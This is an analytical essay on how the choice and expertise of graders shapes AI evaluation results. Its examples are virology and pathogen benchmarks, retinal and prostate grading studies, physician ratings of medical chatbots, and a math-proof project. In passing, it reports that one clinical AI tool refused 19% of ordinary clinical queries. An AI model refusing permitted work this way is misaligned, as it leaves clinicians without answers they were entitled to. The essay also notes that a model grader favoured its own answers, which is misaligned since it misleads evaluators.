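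Another possibility is that each virologist's experience is too narrow. Many questions came from unusual problems their writers had met in their own experiments, which others in the same subfield may never have seen. The SecureBio virologist who wrote the account of the test recalls taking such problems, as a PhD student, to several colleagues who had each worked with different versions of a technique. The baseline rules banned this kind of help, so the baseline measured a specialist working alone for at most half an hour. That is a fair comparison with a chatbot but probably understates what a laboratory can do.

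This explanation overlaps with SecureBio's but has a different consequence for choosing graders. If the experts lacked experience of a particular problem, people who had worked on that exact topic would do better, but a closer match wouldn't help much if the experts had good reasons for disagreeing with the consensus.

Some answer keys may also be wrong. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which AI systems consistently disagreed with the key, which led it to consider how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard. As with the suspicious questions in GPQA, the models may have been right or may have shared a misconception. But wrong keys can't account for most of the experts' misses. Even if wrong keys caused all of GPT-5.6 Sol's misses, a specialist who answered all the other questions correctly would score about 54%, assuming the model rarely agrees with a wrong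 key. The low scores also seem to persist in a revised version of the test, which has 279 questions. Experts score 21.1% on the part without images.

Strict scoring is therefore most of the reason the number looks so low, and the advantage of a group over an individual is the best available explanation for the models' lead. Both matter for grading, because a grader's job is more like deciding whether each statement is true than choosing an answer on GPQA. If matched experts judge about 81% of difficult statements correctly, and do equally well on true and false ones, then s and t are both about 0.8. One such grader would report a 68% success rate for a system whose true rate was 80%. For items this hard, using several matched graders would be much safer than using one.

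### The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test

SecureBio later used the same design for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), which has 100 text-only questions about laboratory work with viruses that biosecurity experts consider especially open to misuse. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists the HPCT among its non-public tests, so models are less likely to have seen the questions. Experts again answered subsets tailored to their specialties, and a score of 31% beats the median expert. A companion test in molecular biology has a baseline of 33%, which Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) defines as the median score of biologists on questions relevant to their expertise.

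Reflection AI ran 13 models on the HPCT, and they scored between 48.3% and 61%. The company warns that the human score of 31% comes from subsets tailored to each expert, not the full test, but it still subtracts that score from its own model's 61% to report a 30-point lead. The invented example shows why the size of that lead is uncertain. The model probably does lead, though, since SecureBio found that GPT-5.5, which scored 64.7%, outperformed every expert who took the test.

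It would be a mistake to conclude from the higher human score that SecureBio matched its experts better on the HPCT than on the VCT. Zhang and colleagues also gave both tests to novices from mostly non-scientific backgrounds, who could search the internet but not use language models:

| Test | Matched experts | Novices with internet access |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.2% | 5.1% |
| HPCT | 31.0% | 10.4% |

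The novices did better on the HPCT too, so its questions are probably easier. They had up to 90 minutes per question, at least three times as long as the experts, but still scored far lower on both tests. As with GPQA, part of the gap on the VCT is by design.

The table has no row for virologists working outside their specialties, so it doesn't show how much of the experts' advantage came from the tailored subsets and how much from general training in virology. If virologists also scored around 20% on VCT questions outside their specialties, matching would have made little difference to the baseline. If they scored 10%, a baseline without matching would have overstated the models' lead over human experts. SecureBio could find out with little extra work by giving each expert a few questions from other experts' subsets.

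Tailoring also used up a small pool of suitable experts. SecureBio found many of its participants at the American Society of Virology's annual meeting, because the project was hard to explain in an email to a stranger. The people who knew a question's topic best had often written or reviewed the question, so they couldn't answer it for the baseline. The narrower the topic, the fewer suitable people remain after these exclusions.

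## Specialist and generalist physicians judging the same cases

Medical studies often have general and specialized doctors read the same photographs or tissue samples, so unlike the virology tests, they can show how much a closer match in expertise helps. But the studies usually treat a specialist panel's decision as the correct reading, so a specialist can score well either by being right or by thinking like the panel.

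### Retinal photographs

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina and cause loss of vision. Doctors look for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, in photographs of the retina and grade it as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In mild disease, the only signs may be a few microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the vessel walls.

For *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues needed an answer key to test a Google AI model. Three retina specialists and three general ophthalmologists independently graded the same photographs. The retina specialists then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus, which became the key. By this key, 210 of 1,813 usable photographs showed moderate or worse disease.

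The table compares each group's grades with the consensus. The last column gives weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones.

| Grader | Moderate or worse disease caught | Other photographs correctly cleared | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina specialists, individually | 74.4–82.1% | 99.1–99.3% | 0.80–0.91 |
| Ophthalmologists, individually | 74.9–76.4% | 97.5–99.1% | 0.80–0.84 |
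| Retina specialists, majority vote | 88.1% | 99.4% | 0.91 |
| Ophthalmologists, majority vote | 83.8% | 98.1% | 0.87 |

Individual retina specialists and ophthalmologists were nearly equal at catching disease, averaging 77.0% and 75.5%, and two of the three retina specialists caught less than any of the ophthalmologists. Voting helped far more than subspecialty training did. The ophthalmologists' majority vote caught slightly more disease than the best single retina specialist, although it produced more false alarms. The specialists' clearest advantage was in avoiding false alarms, as their majority vote produced 10 and the ophthalmologists' produced 31.

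Discussion also helped. It raised the specialists' majority grade on 97 photographs and lowered it on 16. Before the discussion, the specialists had recognized by majority vote only 62 of the 125 photographs that they later agreed showed mild disease. Much of the answer key therefore came from the discussion, and an organizer who hired one retina specialist to write it would have gotten a much worse key.

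Even the specialists' small lead may be overstated, because they were graded against answers they had agreed on themselves. The specialist with a kappa of 0.91 may have been the most accurate grader, or may have been the most persuasive in the discussion. A second panel of retina specialists who took no part in that discussion could provide a fairer answer key.

### What the ophthalmologists got wrong

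The ophthalmologists' vote differed from the consensus on 193 photographs. A retina specialist reviewed these and assigned a likely reason for each disagreement, which gives some idea of how many were real mistakes.

The most common reason, in 69 cases, was a missed microaneurysm, and nearly all of these made the ophthalmologists' grade too low. Another 39 cases involved artifacts, such as dust on the camera lens that looks like disease. In 33 of them, the ophthalmologists graded the eye as worse than the panel did. These are probably ordinary mistakes, since a closer look at the same spot can often settle them. Dust tends to leave the same mark on many photographs, so a panel that compares images can learn to recognize it.

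Other disagreements look more like differences of convention. In 30 cases, the two groups disagreed about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a small hemorrhage, which can determine whether the grade is mild or moderate. The ophthalmologists' grade was too high in 14 of these cases and too low in 16, as expected if the boundary is unclear. In 26 more, the groups disagreed about how extensive the damage was. The retina specialists had also found that the standard definitions left such boundaries unclear, and they agreed on more precise definitions during their discussions. The ophthalmologists took no part in those discussions, so some of their grades may have been marked wrong because they did not know the new definitions.

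The specialists' grades for macular edema, a swelling near the center of the retina, show how much a grading convention can matter. A photograph can't show the swelling directly, so graders looked for fatty deposits nearby. Some of the specialists counted deposits up to twice as far from the center as the study's protocol allowed, so Krause and colleagues left the specialists' individual edema grades out of the analysis. The specialists who used the wider limit might have looked like poor graders against the final key even if they had seen every deposit. Optical coherence tomography, a scan that shows the retina in cross-section, would give a better reference for edema because it doesn't depend on how far from the center a panel looks for deposits.

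A shared convention can create a large gap between two equally good graders. Suppose a grader answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy g, and the answer key has accuracy a. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = g·a + (1 − g)(1 − a)

If a grader and the answer key are each 85% accurate on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, they agree on 74.5% of the questions. A specialist who is also 85% accurate but makes exactly the same mistakes as the panel that wrote the key agrees with it every time. This specialist appears 25.5 points better than the first grader without being more accurate. Real specialists are somewhere between these extremes.

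### How the answer key moved the model's score

Krause and colleagues scored three versions of their model, first against the specialists' majority vote and then against their consensus. They used the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen diseased photograph as more suspicious than one without the disease. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. These are the results for moderate or worse disease:

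| Version of the model | Against the majority vote | Against the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The final model scored the same against the majority vote and the consensus, while the earlier models scored lower against the consensus than against the majority vote. Using the majority vote would therefore have underestimated the model's improvement.

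The effect was larger when the task was to detect any disease, including mild cases. Sharper images raised the score from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus, but by less than 0.01 against the majority vote. The likely reason is that the model could now find small lesions it had missed, since a microaneurysm filled at most one pixel of the original images and about seven of the sharper ones. But the majority vote was "healthy" for 58 of the 125 mild cases, so many of these correct findings would have counted as errors against it.

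Because retina specialists wrote both keys, this comparison shows the effect of discussion, not of a closer match. The published grades also allow an estimate of the effect of the match. A model that agreed perfectly with the consensus about which photographs showed moderate or worse disease would appear to miss 10 of 195 diseased photographs (5%) when scored against the retina specialists' majority vote, and 31 of 207 (15%) when scored against the ophthalmologists' vote. If the consensus is right, a perfect model would appear to miss three times as many diseased photographs with a key written by generalists as with one written by specialists who had only voted.

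This estimate assumes that the consensus is correct. The final model also had an advantage in matching it, because its developers chose its settings using 3,737 other photographs that specialists had graded through the same kind of discussion. The model may have partly learned how such panels draw the boundaries between grades.

### Prostate biopsies

Pathologists judge how aggressive a prostate cancer is by how abnormal the tissue looks under a microscope. They assign it a Gleason grade, which helps doctors predict the course of the disease and choose a treatment. *Low-risk prostate lesions*, an evidence review, describes a study by Egevad in which 73 pathologists and 12 trainees graded cases that an expert panel had already graded. Of their 1,700 gradings, 70.5% agreed with the panel's, 22.5% were lower and 7.0% were higher.

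The numbers work out to 20 cases per reader, so a few difficult cases could have changed the result a lot. When the readers disagreed with the experts, they graded the cancer lower more than three times as often as they graded it higher, a pattern that random carelessness wouldn't normally produce. The readers may have missed signs of aggressive cancer, or the experts may have shared a habit of grading severely. Following the patients could help decide between these explanations, because if the experts were right, the cancers that the readers graded lower should have behaved like higher-grade ones.

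Nakai, Tanaka and colleagues (2015), in *Review by urological pathologists improves the accuracy of Gleason grading*, compared generalists and specialists who were closer in expertise. General pathologists at hospitals affiliated with Nara Medical University in Japan graded biopsies from 755 patients, then two urologic pathologists at the university graded the same biopsies and sent back their results. The title describes the outcome as improved accuracy, but if accuracy means agreement with the two reviewers, the general pathologists could have improved either by recognizing cancer better or by learning how those two grade.

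Specialists in prostate pathology don't always agree with each other either. In a study by Strom, cited in the review, 23 urologic pathologists graded the same cases, and the kappa between pairs ranged from 0.60 to 0.73. In another study, by Bulten, 13 pathologists and two trainees from ten countries reached a median kappa of 0.82 with the consensus of three urologic pathologists. These figures don't show that generalists agree with experts better than experts agree with each other, because Bulten used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, and a consensus is a steadier target than one colleague's opinion. Still, Strom's result means a different expert panel could have produced a different answer key.

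Some researchers deal with this by counting only the cases on which experts agree, but that leaves out the cases for which the choice of grader probably matters most. *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection* tested an AI tool on two sets of biopsies, with 11 pathologists, including urologic specialists, as graders. The tool's weighted kappa was 0.77 on one set and 0.72 on the other, within the pathologists' own range. On the cases where the pathologists had reached a consensus, it rose to 0.90 and 0.86. These higher figures exclude the cases that divided the pathologists, which are probably the hardest.

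### Two groups of doctors rate Med-PaLM 2

In these imaging studies, doctors made diagnoses themselves. Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*, instead asked specialists and generalists to judge the same answers from Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model that Google announced in March 2023.

Specialists at Stanford had sent the questions to a consultation service in 2017 and 2018 while caring for patients. The researchers removed questions that depended on information an outsider couldn't have, such as how often Stanford's doctors ordered a test. Three clinicians without access to the model then chose 20 of the remaining 66.

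Each question received three answers, one from Med-PaLM 2 with web search, one from a generalist physician, and one from a specialist in the same field as the doctor who asked it. One specialist in that field and 11 generalists then ranked the answers by usefulness, without knowing who wrote them. Nobody rated their own answer.

| Comparison | Specialist raters | Generalist raters |
|---|---|---|
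| Preferred the specialist's answer to the model's | About 60% | About 60% |
| Preferred the model's answer to the generalist's | 65% | About half |

Specialist and generalist graders ranked the specialist's answer above the model's equally often, so matching graders' expertise more closely to the question made no visible difference there. The two groups differed only when they compared the model's answer with a generalist's. Singhal and colleagues conclude that highly specialized raters may become important as models approach human performance.

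That is plausible, because a generalist rater may have the same gaps as the generalist who wrote the answer and so not notice what is missing. But each question had only one specialist rater, so 65% means 13 of the 20 questions. If specialists had no preference, they would still favor the model on 13 or more questions about 13% of the time. The result also depends on how the generalists' rankings are combined. The "about half" figure is an average over all 11 raters. When Singhal and colleagues instead took the most common ranking for each question, the generalists also preferred the model's answers to those of their peers.

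The specialists' preference may not reflect accuracy either. Raters judged how useful each answer was, without an answer key. In another part of the study, Med-PaLM 2's median answer to a set of consumer questions was 794 characters long, compared with about 338 for the physicians' answers. If its answers were also longer here, specialists may have valued the extra detail more than generalists did.

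Raters also marked whether any part of an answer was wrong enough that it could harm a patient. The table shows how many of the 20 answers from each source counted as harmless. For the generalists, more than 80% of them had to agree, which was the stricter of two rules.

| Source of the answer | Harmless according to the specialist | Harmless according to over 80% of generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM 2 | 17 | 16 |
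| Generalist | 19 | 17 |
| Specialist | 18 | 15 |

The specialists objected most often to the model's answers, while the generalists objected most often to the specialists' answers. One objection was enough to flag an answer in the first column, but it took three of 11 in the second. With only 20 questions, differences of one to three answers could easily be due to chance. Singhal and colleagues found no substantial difference in harm between the three sources.

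The generalists may have failed five of the specialist answers because sound advice was unfamiliar to them, or the specialist raters may have been too lenient on dangerous answers that resembled their own practice. The consultation service's original written reports may help settle this, since they answered such questions using the records of similar patients. Comparing the 20 answers with those reports would test them against data that neither group of raters had produced.

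Other studies of AI answers have involved doctors from many specialties without making this comparison. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions* (2023), 33 physicians in 17 specialties wrote 284 questions and graded ChatGPT's answers to their own. The median accuracy score was 5.5 out of 6. Each grader's expertise closely matched the topic, but no generalist graded the same answers, so the study can't show whether a generalist would have given higher scores.

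Blankson (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses*, had 52 physicians rank answers to patients' questions from an online forum. They preferred the answers of GPT-4 and Meta AI to those of verified physicians. The survey recorded each rater's specialty, and 14 were surgeons, but the paper reports results only by region and years of experience. To test the effect of matching, the analysis would have to compare each rater's specialty with the topic of each question, because a surgeon is a matched grader only for questions about surgery. Each physician ranked answers to only three questions, so there may be too few matched pairs for a clear result. The same analysis would be useful for newer clinical tools such as OpenEvidence.

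### Subspecialists judge general cardiologists

The judges in the AMIE cardiology studies were all subspecialists, but the studies show which faults subspecialists find in general cardiologists' work and how much the result depends on the study's design.

The latest version is a randomized trial of 107 patients that O'Sullivan and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient, one with AMIE's help and one without. Both had the test reports and the original scans and tracings, and the one with AMIE could also read its assessment and ask it questions.

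The blinded judges were three subspecialists from Stanford's center for inherited heart disease. They chose the better assessment overall and on specific points such as the diagnosis, the need for a referral, further tests and the treatment plan. They also answered yes-or-no questions about whether each assessment had clinically significant errors, missing or unnecessary content, sound reasoning, and advice that might not apply to some groups of patients.

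The judges preferred the assessment written with AMIE's help for 50 patients and the unaided one for 35, and called the other 22 a tie. The aided assessments also did better on treatment plans and further tests, but the two did not clearly differ on diagnosis or referral. They found significant errors in 13.1% of the aided assessments and 24.3% of the unaided ones.

The overall preference is less certain than the reported P value of 0.02 suggests. If AMIE made no difference and each of the 85 untied cases were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 35 would occur about 13% of the time. The difference in omissions is a firmer result, since aided assessments left something out less than half as often as unaided ones.

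The earlier version of the study, *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise*, found a much more one-sided preference. Three general cardiologists assessed 204 patients and, two months later, revised their assessments with access to AMIE's answers. Four subspecialists preferred the revised version for 63.7% of patients and the original for only 3.4%. But both versions came from the same doctor, so a small addition, such as advice to screen the patient's family, could decide the comparison. The trial is a better guide to how much AMIE helps because it compared assessments by different doctors who had worked on the case independently.

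In the earlier study, subspecialists also judged AMIE's own answers and found significant errors in 20.6% of them, compared with 10.8% of the cardiologists' unaided answers. About 92% of the cardiologists' errors were omissions, such as a missed diagnosis or a test they should have ordered, while about 65% of AMIE's errors involved potentially unnecessary care, such as repeat scans.

A general cardiologist who wouldn't have thought of family screening is unlikely to notice that an answer leaves it out, so catching such omissions probably takes a matched grader. Unnecessary care does appear in the answer, but deciding whether another heart scan is excessive for a patient with a rare disease may still take a subspecialist, and two subspecialists might disagree.

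AMIE's help may also have made the assessments more like a subspecialist's without making them more correct. Its developers adapted it with feedback from subspecialists on nine cases. In the earlier study, a specialist chose between several ways of instructing the system and wrote model answers for four of those cases, which AMIE then received as examples. An assessment written with AMIE's help may therefore emphasize what specialists at an inherited-disease clinic like to see, such as genetic testing and newer drugs. That emphasis may well be good medicine, but it isn't proven to be just because judges from such a clinic prefer it. Following patients to see whose plans led to better results would be a stronger test.

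The trial's judges may also have been stricter than those in the earlier study. Subspecialists found significant errors in 10.8% of the unaided assessments in the earlier study and 24.3% in the trial, although the patients came from the same center and had a similar mix of diseases. The trial also used more cardiologists and withheld genetic test results, and either difference could explain the increase. The published percentages are consistent with a single judgment per case in both studies, which leaves no way to separate the judges' standards from the cardiologists' performance. If a second subspecialist had judged even 30 of the cases, the results would have given some idea of how much the error rate depended on the judge.

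## Two 2026 studies of clinical AI tools with opposite results

In two June 2026 studies, physicians compared general-purpose AI models with a tool built for doctors, and the results were opposite. The general models won in the study whose graders were not known to specialize in the questions' subjects, but the clinical tool won in the other, where every grader worked in the question's specialty. The studies differed in too many other ways to show that the specialists noticed what other doctors had missed.

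The tool in both studies was OpenEvidence, a chatbot that draws on medical literature to answer clinicians' questions.

### The NYU study

A team at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, and the University of Texas at Austin published its results in *Nature Medicine* on June 12. The team also tested UpToDate Expert AI, the chatbot of a widely used medical reference service. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic beat both clinical tools on 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 500 tasks from OpenAI's HealthBench, and 100 real queries that NYU Langone's clinicians had typed into the hospital's own version of GPT during their work.

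Physicians graded only the answers to the real queries. Twelve of them scored correctness, completeness, safety and clarity from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written an answer. Three randomly chosen physicians scored each answer, according to the *Peer Review File* that the journal published with the study. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, gives these averages:

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
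| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google's AI Overview (search summaries) | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, but they agreed much less about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.10–0.20. Their scores were within one point of each other 89–95% of the time, but that would be common whenever most answers get a 3 or a 4.

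The two clinical tools seem to have lost points for different reasons. UpToDate Expert AI refused to answer 19% of the queries. If each refusal got the lowest score on all four qualities, the tool averaged about 3.68 on the queries it did answer, roughly level with Gemini. If refusals instead got full marks for safety, the average was about 3.50.

OpenEvidence rarely refused to answer, but it scored only 2.84 on clarity. If the overall score is a simple average of the four qualities, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three. That is still below the general models' overall scores, so poor presentation probably explains only part of the gap. In optional notes on low-scoring answers, the physicians made 18 complaints about disorganization, 13 of them about OpenEvidence. Of their 20 complaints about factual errors, only 4 were about OpenEvidence, compared with 3 each for GPT-5.2 and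 Claude.

### Matching by registered specialty

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite before the end of June. They started with 3,600 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence between June 7 and 14, 100 from each of 36 specialties. Claude Opus 4.6 lightly reworded each question to remove identifying details.

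The researchers looked up each grader's specialty in the national registry of US healthcare providers. The survey software randomly assigned each grader up to 18 questions from that specialty. For each question, it randomly chose two of four systems (OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) and showed their answers side by side. Graders therefore couldn't choose their own questions, unlike the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam.

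A registered specialty is a broad category, though. The sample questions under "Oncology / Hematology" include one about a rectal cancer trial and one about infections in people with hereditary spherocytosis, an inherited disorder of red blood cells. A leukemia specialist would count as matched to both. These graders worked in the question's specialty, but not necessarily in its subfield. Under this rule, the general cardiologist in the LMNA example would be a suitable grader.

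The paper also leaves unclear how each question was assigned a specialty. It describes the questions as coming from users in 36 specialties, but also as matched to graders by clinical topic. If a question's specialty was that of the user who asked it, a cardiologist's question about a rash would go to another cardiologist.

OpenEvidence recruited the graders by email between June 16 and 21:

| | Had an OpenEvidence account | Never had one | Total |
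|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed | 5,025 | 6,975 | 12,000 |
| Responded | 121 | 93 | 214 |
| Completed the evaluation | 78 | 71 | 149 |

Account holders were almost twice as likely to respond, and they made up 52.3% of the final graders. Only about one in 80 of the physicians contacted completed the evaluation, a rate that could leave a rare specialty with no graders. Graders rated answers to 620 of the 3,600 questions, covering 30 of the 36 specialties.

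### What the win difference measures

For each pair of answers, graders chose the better one on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. They could call an answer somewhat better or much better, or call the two about equal. The main result for each system is its win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses)/comparisons

For example, graders found OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of their comparisons, less accurate in 14.7%, and about equal in the other 40.3%. Its win difference against GPT-5.5 was therefore 30.3 percentage points. The main analysis averages each system's results against the other three, weighting each opponent equally. The table gives the results for accuracy, including results from a separate set of 187 HealthBench questions.

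| System | OpenEvidence users' questions | HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +14.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −9.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | −2.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −8.0 |

OpenEvidence also led on the other four qualities, with its largest lead, 38.8 points, in source quality. But most of the preferences for its accuracy were mild. When the researchers counted only "much better" ratings as wins and losses, its lead in accuracy fell from 24.7 points to 9.6. A system can also win by giving the less wrong of two answers, so a win difference can't show whether either answer was correct.

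The smaller lead on HealthBench could mean that using questions from its own users favored OpenEvidence. It could also be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap (18.4 to 30.8 points on its users' questions and 3.3 to 25.3 on HealthBench).

Feng and colleagues report that graders agreed 74.1–76.9% of the time, but they count any two ratings within one step of each other on the five-step scale as agreement. Suppose 40% of all ratings were "about equal", 25% were "somewhat better" in each direction and 5% were "much better" in each direction. Two graders who rated at random in these proportions would agree 74% of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.23–0.38 for four of the qualities and 0.09 for verifiability. Feng and colleagues call most of these values moderate to high, which seems generous.

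Agreement may have been low partly because two-thirds of the graders, whose ratings produced the main results, saw the answers without their citations. They still had to rate source quality and verifiability, presumably from the guidelines and studies mentioned in the text.

Speed may be another reason. The median time per rating was 127 seconds, enough to read about 500 words at an ordinary pace. The two answers about bariatric surgery that the paper prints as an example are together longer than that, and graders also had to make five judgments. A specialist working this fast can notice a familiar mistake but can't check a reference. Graders have to rely on what they already know, so closeness to the topic may matter more.

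### What differed besides the matching

| | NYU's physician ratings | Matched study |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the questions | 100 queries to NYU Langone's GPT | 620 queries to OpenEvidence |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Website, February 2026 | API, June 2026 |
| Graders' task | Score one answer from 1 to 4 | Compare two answers |
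| Qualities judged | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity | Accuracy, completeness, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability |
| Graders | 12 physicians | 149 physicians in 36 states |

Each team took its questions from users of a system on the winning side. This may have affected the results, because doctors probably ask a tool the kind of question they expect it to answer well. In *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), Eric Oermann, the NYU study's senior author, suggests that the questions also differed in length, with NYU's physicians asking short ones and the matched study using far longer ones. Yet all 20 sample questions in the matched study's paper are one sentence or shorter, so either the sample is unrepresentative or length wasn't the main difference.

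The question source can't explain the whole reversal, because both teams also used HealthBench. The NYU team had a panel of three AI models score the answers, and GPT-5.2 got 88.0 out of 100 while OpenEvidence got 62.6. In the matched study, physicians ranked OpenEvidence first on HealthBench questions too. But the teams used different samples of questions, and the NYU team collected OpenEvidence's HealthBench answers in September 2025, five months before the general models' answers. OpenEvidence may have improved a lot by June 2026.

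The two studies graded different qualities, which favored different systems. The matched study left out clarity, on which OpenEvidence had done worst at NYU, and added source quality and verifiability, which suit a tool built to cite medical literature. But OpenEvidence also won on accuracy and completeness, so the added qualities don't account for its first place.

The studies also differed in how they presented the answers. A peer reviewer suggested that the NYU team match the length or format of answers across systems, but the team declined because formatting is part of the product clinicians use. The matched study showed both answers in the same layout. It also used OpenEvidence's API, a direct connection between programs, partly because copying text from a website can spoil its format. If copying spoiled the format in the NYU study, it would have lowered OpenEvidence's clarity score.

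Length affected the comparisons too. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its pairs, and every system won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was longer. GPT-5.5 may therefore have come last partly because its answers were short. OpenEvidence still led by 17.2 points when its answer was shorter, so length doesn't explain its win.

### Criticisms and replies

OpenEvidence publicly criticized the NYU study. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes the company's objection that general models had already seen the public test questions and answers. The company also complained that HealthBench rewards arbitrary style choices, citing a case where its tool lost 20% for omitting a particular email header. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, told Palmer that AI graders tend to reward "family resemblance".

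These objections apply mainly to the two public tests. The NYU team replied that no model could have trained on its 100 private queries, and it treats physicians' ratings of the answers to those queries as its main evidence. OpenEvidence has correctly pointed out that these ratings were a late addition. The December 2025 version of *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) used only the two public tests, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the grader. A referee objected that an OpenAI model was grading another OpenAI model on OpenAI's benchmark, and the editor asked for a blinded evaluation by clinicians.

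Evidence is no weaker for having been added at a referee's request. A score can also depend heavily on the grader. In the same round of review, the team replaced GPT-4.1 as grader with the panel of three models, and OpenEvidence's HealthBench score fell from 74.3 to 62.6, apparently for the same answers.

UpToDate's owner made a stronger criticism, that the physician ratings relied on a small sample nobody else could reproduce. The NYU team released its scoring guide and some sample questions but not the full set, so outsiders can't check whether the 100 queries were typical or which specialties they covered.

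OpenEvidence also accused the NYU team of hiding a conflict of interest and asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the paper. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports the company's claim that the researchers wanted access to its API for a competing product and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after it refused. Oermann replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests under the journal's rules. The team submitted the paper on December 1, 2025, but we would need to know when the company refused to tell whether that date supports its claim. The December version disclosed that Oermann consulted for Google, whose model later ranked first in the physicians' ratings.

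The matched study has a more obvious conflict of interest. OpenEvidence approached the researchers three days after the NYU paper appeared, according to Palmer, and the recruitment emails began the next day. The company supplied the queries, helped design the data collection, ran the survey and paid the graders. The study hadn't gone through peer review by late July.

Feng and colleagues reply that none of them is affiliated with OpenEvidence. They fixed their analysis plan in advance, analyzed the data without knowing which system was which, and released the questions, answers and ratings. These steps protect against a biased analysis, but not against a biased choice of questions or graders. Some graders may also have guessed whose tool they were testing, because the emails came from OpenEvidence.

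Familiarity with OpenEvidence may have increased its lead. Its win difference for accuracy was 33.8 points among physicians with accounts and 22.6 among those without. Familiarity can't fully explain the lead, because physicians without accounts also put OpenEvidence first.

### Could matching have reversed the ranking?

The formula for the measured success rate implies that poor matching usually shrinks the difference between two systems. Poor matching doesn't change which one is ahead if graders do better than chance and judge both systems equally accurately. Neither study used simple right-or-wrong grades, but the same reasoning suggests that general carelessness or ignorance alone wouldn't reverse a ranking.

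Graders could rank the worse system higher if they find its mistakes harder to spot. Suppose OpenEvidence is right 85% of the time and a general model 80%, and a grader outside the specialty passes 90% of right answers from both. The grader rejects 80% of OpenEvidence's wrong answers but only 40% of the general model's, because the general model's are more fluent. OpenEvidence then scores 79.5% and the general model 84%. A matched grader who caught both systems' mistakes equally well would put OpenEvidence ahead.

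This idea has some support. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved in the NYU study, told Spichak that its ratings would favor general models because they are more fluent and conversational. But specialists could also prefer fluent answers, and nobody has measured whether fluency makes non-specialists miss more mistakes than specialists do.

Other evidence suggests that OpenEvidence could have won without specialist graders. In the matched study, GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judged the same pairs of answers as the physicians and generally agreed with them on which system was best, although these models weren't chosen for any medical specialty. They are an imperfect substitute for doctors from other specialties, especially as GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers. Still, the agreement makes it more likely that the questions, the newer versions of the systems or the way the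 answers were displayed helped OpenEvidence.

Clinical tools also did well on NOHARM, a safety test from the ARISE research network that scored answers using a harm rating system built for the test. Palmer reports severe errors in 2.9–5.4% of cases for four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, and in 8.9–24.6% for general models. Because NOHARM measures harm rather than overall quality, it can't show which of the two June studies was right.

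Feng and colleagues could have isolated the effect of matching by sending a random quarter of the questions to graders from other specialties. Other researchers could still run this comparison, since the answers are public. The NYU team may already have some of the data. It assigned raters at random, so some probably received queries in their own specialty, and the team could compare their scores on those queries with the other physicians' scores for the same answers. With only 12 raters and 100 queries, however, there may be too few such cases to detect anything but a large effect.

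## First Proof: research proofs refereed by specialists in each problem's area

In research mathematics, only a few people may be able to tell whether a proof establishes its claim, even though a yes-or-no question should be easier to grade than medical advice. First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, gives AI systems problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. The first round had no appointed graders. For the second, the project recruited specialists in each problem's area to grade the proofs.

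In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released the first batch, ten questions from their own research, in *First Proof* (2026) and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could work on the questions for a week, and mathematicians discussed the attempts on a message board. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the organizers then found some solutions nearly impossible to vet and sometimes struggled to tell how much of the work the AI had done by itself.

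OpenAI claimed, based on feedback from experts, that some of its own solutions were probably correct. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* gives two versions of this claim, one with five solutions and one with six, which differ only on problem 2. The Sociable presents six as the later count, but it also reports that mathematicians had found possible holes in at least one of the six, so OpenAI may have started with six and dropped problem 2.

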